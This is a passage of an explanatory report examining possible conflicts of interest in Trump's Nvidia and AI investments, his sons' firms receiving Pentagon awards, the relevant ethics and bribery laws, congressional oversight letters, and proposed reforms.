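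Nobody has shown that Trump ordered any of the trades. CNBC said the filings contain no evidence that he did, or that his advisers had access to classified intelligence, according to The Dispute Index's *Trump Nvidia stock* (2026). But the filings could hardly provide such evidence, because they list each trade's date and approximate size but not who decided on it. Quartz (2026) has linked the accounts to JPMorgan, Schwab, UBS and Stephens. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Robert Garcia asked the president to name the managers who direct his trades.

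### Huang's return to Nvidia

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, amid an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted him. Trump then told Nvidia's board that Huang's return would not threaten national security, and the company reinstated him later that month. Tangermann reports that Trump joined a board meeting to press for the reinstatement. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on the day of the announcement, and the Financial Times estimated that this raised the value of Trump's stake by up to $15 million. His actual gain is unknown because his trades since October are not yet public.

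Trump told reporters he had been "a little concerned" by some "pretty big dips" in the share price and thought he had done "a great thing for our country".

The best evidence that the president's investments might affect his decisions is that he intervened personally on behalf of Nvidia when he had every reason to know that he owned a lot of its stock. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* (2026) points out that he stood to lose large sums from Huang's departure and gain from Huang's return.

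Still, he might have helped even if he had owned no shares. Huang was one of his closest allies in Silicon Valley, and the administration was planning to designate Nvidia a "national champion", according to the Wall Street Journal. The intervention also had little to do with AI regulation, so it is better evidence of how he treats Nvidia than of why he opposes new rules.

### Other explanations for the policy

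The policy came before most of the investments. Trump repealed Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. A few weeks earlier, at the end of 2024, his Nvidia stake was worth at most $1.3 million. He had not yet invested his fortune in AI, so it is unlikely to have caused that decision. The investments could have influenced later decisions, such as canceling the first model-review order in May 2026.

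His Nvidia stake is also only "a fraction of his vast holdings", according to a New York Times passage quoted by Political Wire. Quartz reports that he disclosed more than $1.4 billion of cryptocurrency income for 2025. The $15 million could still matter to him, but crypto policy would be a better place to look for a financial motive.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
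| Rivalry with China | Few rules at home, strict limits on chip exports | Fits the domestic policy, but not obviously the H200 sales |
| Economic growth | Few rules, faster data center construction | Fits well |
| Donors | Policies that help the largest donors | Fits some decisions, though most of the gifts The Lever counted came after the repeal |
| Advisers' convictions | Changes in policy when different advisers get involved | Fits the cancellation in May 2026, after David Sacks got involved |
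| Family assets | Special help for companies the family owns | Fits Huang's return, but not the first-day repeal |

The president attributes his AI policy to rivalry with China, and chip exports are the best test of that explanation. If he mainly wanted to keep AI away from China, he would probably not let Nvidia sell its second-best chip there. The Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Stake in Nvidia Grew to as Much as $62 Million* (2026), reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also held off on restricting a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

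The administration's supporters argue that selling chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and takes business away from Chinese chipmakers. The argument is serious, but it would also justify almost anything Nvidia wanted. Helping Nvidia's shareholders doesn't fully explain the 25% fee, since a president who cared only about the share price would not have charged it. Security doesn't fully explain it either, because a president who thought the chips were dangerous would not have allowed the sales.

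Trump's desire for economic growth probably explains more of the domestic policy. He has called AI and data centers the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", and in July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centers. If he believes this, he would oppose a slowdown whatever he owned. Bargaining with China may also have affected his tone in September. Herald Economy mentions a view that he was emphasizing America's lead in AI to strengthen his position before a summit with President Xi.

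These motives can coexist. Trump could sincerely believe that AI will make the country rich, listen to advisers and donors who agree, and welcome the gains to his own portfolio. In that case, he might have chosen the same policy without the investments, but having them would give him less reason to notice evidence against it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Records from the banks could show who ordered the trades. Managers who use an automated strategy make similar trades for many clients at once. If those clients also bought Nvidia on 6 January 2026, in proportion to the size of their accounts, Trump almost certainly did not order that purchase. The managers would need to explain the purchase if his was the only account that made it.

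The total size of his stock portfolio would also help show whether his Nvidia holdings came from tracking indexes. If Nvidia made up about 8% of the indexes his managers follow, an indexed portfolio would have to total roughly $160 million to $775 million to hold $13 million to $62 million of Nvidia. A much smaller portfolio would mean that somebody had deliberately bought extra.

The most useful documents on the policy itself would be the memos behind the H200 decision and the canceled order. If officials had recommended selling the chips before Trump got involved, and had weighed the risks of China getting them, the strategic explanation would be more convincing. Nvidia's board minutes could show what reasons Trump gave for bringing Huang back. Raskin also asked 1789 Capital for its communications with federal officials and its research on the companies it bought. That research could show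 whether the firm expected its companies to succeed for ordinary business reasons or because it had heard about upcoming government decisions.

It is hard to test whether Trump favors companies he owns shares in over similar ones he doesn't, because his accounts hold shares in so many large American companies that few are left to compare. These broad holdings also mean that almost any policy that raises the stock market makes him richer.

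A clearer test would be for the president to sell his AI stocks, or put them in a real blind trust whose trustee replaced them with other investments. If he still opposed binding rules and wanted to sell chips to China, his own portfolio would be a much less plausible explanation, though his sons' investments could still be one.

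## What the law allows and who has tried to investigate

Much of what the critics object to would be legal even if they are right about the motives. The main conflict-of-interest law exempts the president and does not count his adult children's interests. An adviser who does a friend a favor can break federal ethics rules, but the usual penalty is discipline by his employer.

| Rule | Who must obey it | Does it cover the adult sons' gains? | Penalty |
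|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. 208) | Executive branch employees, but not the president or vice president | No | Up to one year in prison, or five if willful |
| Ethics rules on misuse of office and impartiality | The same employees | Yes, if an official acts to benefit a friend | Discipline, up to dismissal |
| Procurement rules | Officials who award contracts | Yes, if they favor a company because of its owners | Discipline, or loss of the contract |
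| Disclosure of stock trades | The president, senior officials and members of Congress | No | $200 for a late report |
| Bribery statute (18 U.S.C. 201) | Anyone who gives or takes a bribe | Yes, if a payment to them buys an official act | Up to 15 years in prison |
| Emoluments clauses of the Constitution | The president and, for foreign payments, other officials | Probably not | None specified |

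Section 208 makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to participate personally and substantially in a decision, such as a loan or contract, in which he knows he has a financial interest. Prosecutors do not have to show that he meant to profit or that the decision was bad. The law also counts the interests of his spouse, minor children, general partners and outside employer, but not those of his adult children or friends.

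This gap also matters outside the Trump family. Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg founded Cerberus, a private equity firm that owns several Pentagon contractors. He has given up his stake but reserved the right to transfer it to trusts for his adult children, according to the August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Under Section 208, those trusts' profits would not ordinarily count as his.

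The Justice Department argued in 1974 that a president could not do his constitutional job if he had to withdraw from decisions, and Congress wrote the president's exemption into law in 1989. Someone else can decide when a deputy secretary steps aside, but only the president can sign a bill or command the armed forces. That is a good reason to let a president make decisions about companies he owns shares in, but a much weaker reason to let him keep the shares.

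### An adviser who asks for a loan to a friend's company

Nobody has reported that Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who requested the Vulcan loan, had any financial interest in the company. Section 208 does not apply to him unless he had one.

The rule against misusing public office is a better fit, because it bars federal employees from using their positions for the private gain of friends. In June 2026 the watchdog group CREW (2026) asked the White House counsel and the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate whether Navarro or anyone else had broken it. CREW cites an official example in which an employee breaks the rule by asking within the agency for faster action on a delayed export license for a friend's firm.

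The Vulcan case resembles this example, except that the friend in the example had asked for help and owned the firm. CREW acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Trump Jr. or his firm, 1789 Capital, discussed the loan with any government employee. Navarro could also say that getting magnets made in America is part of his job.

To show a violation, an investigator would need evidence that Navarro knew of Trump Jr.'s interest and acted at least partly to benefit him. Navarro's knowledge might be easy to establish. The January 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a Bloomberg report about 1789 Capital's investments in defense and rare-earth magnet startups, published on 26 August 2025, before the White House request reached Pentagon lending staff around September or October. His motive would be much harder to prove, and the evidence would probably have to come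 from his messages or from what he told colleagues.

Under a separate rule, employees are to stay out of matters in which a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. The rule applies most clearly when a party to the matter is someone with whom the employee has or seeks a financial relationship. In the July letter from Senator Schiff's office, the senators argue that Navarro may have had such a relationship with Trump Jr., who promoted Navarro's book on his show. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because Vulcan was the party seeking the loan, Trump Jr. was a partner in one of its investors, and it is unclear whether a friendly plug for a book counts as a financial relationship. The senators also cite the rule's broader provision for other circumstances that raise doubts about impartiality.

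CREW mentions one criminal law that could apply, which bars federal employees from acting as someone else's agent before an agency. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would need evidence that Navarro was representing Vulcan or Trump Jr. and not just the White House.

CREW also argues that Pentagon staff likely broke the rules if they gave Vulcan preferential treatment at the White House's request. This seems too harsh on the staff, because a president's aides may legitimately tell a department that magnets are urgent, and an employee who works late on an urgent loan has not necessarily favored anyone. The case would be stronger if staff had objected and political appointees had overruled them, which CREW asked the inspector general to check.

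Even a clear violation might have few consequences, because the White House disciplines its own employees. In February 2017 Kellyanne Conway, then an adviser to Trump, told television viewers to "go buy Ivanka's stuff". The Office of Government Ethics recommended disciplining her for using her position to endorse a product, but the White House only counseled her.

### A president who owns shares in a contractor

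The rule that Conway broke does not apply to the president. Trump therefore did not violate it when he told an audience to "go out and buy a Dell" while he owned Dell shares and the Navy was considering Dell's bid. An aide who said the same in an official capacity would probably have violated it.

Trump's officials have to follow stricter rules on their own holdings than he does. Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary in charge of AI, owned shares in Elon Musk's company xAI worth $500,000 to $1 million when the Pentagon offered it a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The Office of Government Ethics ordered him to sell, and he later did. Section 208 covers Michael, though he would have broken it only if he took a substantial part in that decision without a waiver. It does not cover the president, who could have owned the same shares and approved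 the contract.

The STOCK Act of 2012 requires the president to disclose any stock trade above $1,000 within 30 days of learning about it, and no later than 45 days after it happens. The $200 fee for a late report is trivial for someone making million-dollar trades. The public may also learn about a trade too late to object before a related government decision.

The same law confirms that insider trading rules apply to the president. To prove a violation, prosecutors would have to show that he traded on important confidential information, or passed it to someone who did. If independent managers really chose his stocks without his input, there would be no case.

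The Constitution's domestic emoluments clause also allows a president a salary but no "other Emolument from the United States, or any of them", meaning the states. Lawyers disagree about whether an emolument is any profit or only payment for services. On the broad reading, a president might violate the clause by owning shares in a company with federal contracts, and most large American companies have them. That seems too broad, but the narrow reading would let a government agency enrich the president through ordinary business.

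The foreign emoluments clause bars federal officials from accepting payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent. It could apply if Trump himself shared in the profits of a sale to a Gulf state, but his sons hold no federal office, so it does not bar them from keeping their own profits.

Several plaintiffs sued Trump over his hotels during his first term, but the cases did not settle what counts as an emolument. An appeals court ruled that individual members of Congress could not bring such a case, and the Supreme Court dismissed the remaining lawsuits in January 2021, after he had left office.

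### When a benefit to the sons would be a bribe

The bribery statute is the most serious law that could apply to the sons' gains. It covers payments to a third person in return for an official act, so shares given to a president's son could be a bribe. Prosecutors would have to prove that somebody corruptly offered or accepted the benefit in return for influencing an official act.

Suppose a robot company gives an adviser 1% of its shares, and an official agrees to award it a contract in return. Everyone who knowingly took part could be guilty. Now suppose the company gives him the shares because it hopes officials will notice his famous name, and they award the contract to avoid trouble with his father. The money and the result are the same, but nobody has made a corrupt bargain. Most of the suspicion about the sons' companies concerns something like the second situation.

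An investment would be even harder to treat as a bribe, because a venture fund pays for its shares. Prosecutors could examine whether the company sold the shares at a discount, but a fund that paid the same price as other investors received no obvious gift.

A case against the president himself would be even harder because the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. United States* (2024), gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts and limited prosecutors' use of evidence about those acts. The majority suggested that a bribery case could still rely on the public record of the act and evidence of what the president demanded or received.

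### The rewritten procurement rules

The Federal Acquisition Regulation governs most federal purchases. CREW quotes its instruction that officials act "with complete impartiality and with preferential treatment for none". In April 2025 Trump ordered a rewrite to keep mainly the provisions required by statute, and agencies began using new text that year, before the formal rulemaking. CREW quotes the older version, so that wording may not survive. But the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 still requires open competition for most large purchases, with some exceptions, and only Congress can repeal it.

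The regulation gives little support to CREW's complaint about the $620 million, because that money is a loan and the regulation covers purchases. It would apply to ordinary contracts, such as Dell's and any that Vulcan has won.

A losing bidder can challenge a contract in court, as Minburn has done with Dell's. A bidder that alleges bias must overcome a strong presumption that officials acted in good faith, which usually takes clear and convincing evidence. Minburn's complaint about missing products is much easier to prove than favoritism would be. With a loan, there may be no losing bidder. A magnet company that never knew the Pentagon was choosing a borrower would struggle to show it had a right to sue, and taxpayers generally have no such right.

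Another law bars officials from leaking bids and confidential evaluations before they award a contract. Trump Jr. has said that 1789 Capital understands the administration's aims because "we helped craft some of that messaging". In a letter to the inspector general, Garcia (2026), the top Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote that this remark "all but openly admits" that the family uses inside information. The remark is weaker evidence than that. Knowing that an administration wants more drones helps an investor, but anyone can learn that from its speeches. It would be illegal for an official to tell Trump Jr. what a competitor had bid before the contract was awarded.

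### The letters and the inspector general's audit

Democrats and CREW sent at least seven letters to the administration about these awards in 2026.

| Date | From | To | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Kim | Pentagon | Reply on 10 March |
| 24 March | Warren and Blumenthal | Pentagon | None reported |
| 8 May | Representative Garcia | Inspector general | None reported |
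| 2 June | Five Democrats | White House | None reported |
| 3 June | CREW | White House counsel and inspector general | None reported |
| 30 July | Senators Schiff, Warren and Blumenthal | Pentagon lending office | None reported |
| 4 August | Warren, Blumenthal, Senator Duckworth and Garcia | Inspector general | Audit under way by 21 November |

The January letter asked for answers by 5 February, according to *Warren Presses Hegseth on DOD Deals With Firms Tied to Trump Jr* (Salcedo, 2026). The Pentagon replied more than a month late and addressed only employees' own holdings, explaining that supervisors in the lending office give employees' financial disclosure forms a second review. The senators objected in their follow-up that this would not catch an employee who favors the president's family out of fear or ambition (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

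In the June letter, Senator Warren's office gave the White House two weeks to explain Navarro's role. By August, the senators were still complaining that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had explained how officials made these awards.

The $3.2 billion request is dated 4 August. ABC News dates it to May, probably because Garcia had sent his own request on 8 May. In it, he listed 12 companies and asked whether officials had followed the rules for each award. The August request was for the inspector general to identify every award since January 2025 to a company affiliated with the family, and to check whether officials shared confidential information with outside investors.

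Five of the 14 items listed in the August letter concern the private interests of Pentagon officials such as Feinberg and Michael rather than the Trump family. The letter also includes a PsiQuantum contract from April 2025, five months before 1789 Capital invested in that company, and misdates the Vulcan loan to August 2025. These problems do not undermine the request, but the 14 items are questions rather than findings of favoritism.

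On 21 November, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Audit Targets 'Improper Influence' Risks After Trump Sons-Linked Firms Secured $3.2B* (2026) reported that the inspector general was auditing awards to defense technology startups. The article describes the audit's subject as funding safeguards, which suggests that it mainly concerns the Pentagon's procedures. An audit usually tests whether controls work, while an investigation looks for misconduct by particular people. This audit could therefore establish whether anyone at the Pentagon checks for the family's interests without deciding whether Vulcan received favorable treatment.

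It may also miss the most important witness, Navarro, because he works at the White House. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand records from the department and subpoena its contractors, but has no authority over the White House.

There are reasons to doubt the audit's independence. Trump dismissed the previous Pentagon inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with other departments' watchdogs, according to Shane (2025), in *VA, DOD oversight questioned after Trump inspector general firings*. A federal judge later found the firings illegal because Trump had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice, but did not reinstate anyone. Newhouse (2025), in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*, reported that lawmakers of both parties feared the administration's later changes would discourage whistleblowers and weaken the watchdogs.

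The new inspector general, Platte Moring, decided to audit the startup awards even though he had declined four earlier requests from Democrats in March and April 2026, including one about the Pentagon's role in acquiring a Qatari jet for the president. He may have thought that the complaints about the awards had more substance, or that an audit of procedures was a safe way to answer them.

### The comparison with Hunter Biden

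By early October 2026 a Republican senator had called for the Judiciary Committee to subpoena Trump Jr. and Hunter Biden, ABC News reported. The Republican-led Senate Intelligence Committee had already subpoenaed Trump Jr. in 2019 about his contacts with Russians.

Hunter Biden joined the board of the Ukrainian gas company Burisma in 2014, while his father was vice president and led the Obama administration's policy on Ukraine. Hunter had little experience in the gas industry, and the company paid him about $1 million a year at first. House Republicans opened an impeachment inquiry in 2023 and accused Joe Biden of taking part in a scheme to sell influence. They did not produce direct evidence that he had changed policy to benefit his son, and the House never voted on impeachment.

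| | Hunter Biden | Donald Trump Jr. |
|---|---|---|
| Father's position | Vice president when he joined Burisma | President |
| Source of the business | Mostly foreign companies | Mostly American companies, some with federal awards |
| Evidence of official help | None showing a policy change for his benefit | A White House request for the Vulcan loan, with the motive disputed |
| Congressional testimony about the business | Yes, in February 2024 | None |
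| Criminal convictions | Gun and tax offenses, later pardoned | None |

Hunter Biden's and Donald Trump Jr.'s surnames almost certainly helped them get business opportunities, and there is no proof that either father acted to enrich his son. Foreign money carries an added risk because a foreign company may be seeking influence over US policy for its own government. Burisma's owner was also facing corruption investigations. But Trump Jr.'s companies receive much larger amounts, directly from the government his father runs, and a White House aide intervened for one of them.

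A jury convicted Hunter Biden of lying about his drug use when he bought a gun, and he pleaded guilty to tax offenses. These convictions had little to do with the accusation of influence peddling and don't show whether his father did him favors. Trump Jr.'s clean record doesn't rule out that he received favors.

Anyone who thought Burisma justified years of hearings should want at least a few about Vulcan, where the evidence of official help is stronger. It would be just as inconsistent to dismiss the Burisma payments as a private matter and then call the Vulcan loan proven corruption.

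Joe Biden pardoned his son in December 2024 for any federal offenses he may have committed over a period of almost 11 years. Trump could do the same for his sons and Navarro before he leaves office in January 2029. Without a pardon, the next administration would still have time to examine a loan from late 2025, because the usual limit on federal prosecutions is five years.

### What committees can compel from January 2027

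The Congress elected in November 2026 convenes on 3 January 2027. In each chamber, the majority party chooses the committee chairs, who can usually issue subpoenas or get their committees to approve them. When control changes, the senior minority member of each committee normally becomes its chair. Garcia is the senior Democrat on House Oversight, Jamie Raskin on House Judiciary, and Blumenthal on the Senate's investigations subcommittee, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia, Senator Elizabeth Warren, Senator Richard Blumenthal* (2026). In any chamber that the Democrats control, the members who wrote these letters could back their questions with subpoenas.

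Investigators would probably get further with companies than with the White House. Vulcan, 1789 Capital and the banks that manage the president's accounts have no executive privilege, the power that presidents claim to keep their staff's advice confidential. 1789 Capital's emails and the terms of its share purchases might reveal more than a long fight over Navarro's testimony.

Subpoenas for the president's own financial records face a stricter test. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether Congress needs a president's papers to write legislation and whether it has asked for more than it needs. A committee working on a specific bill about presidents' shares would have a better case than one looking for embarrassing trades. Even then, the process is slow. The committee that subpoenaed Trump's accountants in April 2019 did not settle the case until September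 2022.

If a witness refuses to appear, Congress can ask the Justice Department to prosecute. Biden's Justice Department prosecuted Navarro for defying a congressional subpoena, and he went to prison, but Trump's would be unlikely to prosecute him again. A committee could sue instead, but might wait years for a ruling. Schiff's July letter also asked the lending office to preserve its messages and suspend any automatic deletion. That request may therefore be more useful than the letter's questions, because a later Congress or prosecutor could still use the records.

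### Proposed reforms and the objections to them

The Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would require a new code of conduct for employees of the Pentagon's lending office and other Pentagon investment arms. The Senate Armed Services Committee also considered barring the office from buying shares in companies partly owned by the president, other senior officials or their families. The August letter asks the inspector general whether either measure would have blocked any of the Pentagon's share purchases since 2025.

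Neither the code nor the ban would obviously have stopped the Vulcan deal. The code would apply to employees, but the request came from the White House. The ban would cover share purchases, not loans like the one Vulcan got. It might have covered the Pentagon's warrants, depending on the wording, but it was the Commerce Department that bought Vulcan shares directly.

Banning all awards to companies in which the president's family owns shares would close these gaps but cause bigger problems. 1789 Capital owns small stakes in SpaceX and Anduril, so the military would lose one of its main rocket companies and a major weapons supplier. A relative could also disqualify a company by buying a few shares. Congress could avoid most of these problems by applying the ban only above an ownership threshold, such as 5%, and by making an exception when there is no good alternative supplier.

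Congress could instead require companies to disclose the family's stakes when they apply for federal money. That would close the gap in the Pentagon's current system, but it could backfire, because the officials choosing a winner would know which bidders the president's sons had stakes in. It would be safer to send the disclosures to a separate ethics office, which could review the award before it became final.

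The president's own shares need a different rule. In July 2025 a Senate committee approved a bill from Senator Josh Hawley to ban stock trading by members of Congress and future presidents and vice presidents. The bill would have exempted Trump during his current term. Some Republicans objected that such bans would discourage successful people from running for office. That concern is fair when a ban would force someone to sell a family business, but it is weaker for shares in Dell or Nvidia, which an official could replace with a broad index fund at little cost.

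Trump could veto any of these measures, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. An amendment to the annual defense bill has a better chance than a separate ethics bill, because many Republicans would be reluctant to vote against military funding. The last time Trump vetoed a defense bill, in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days.
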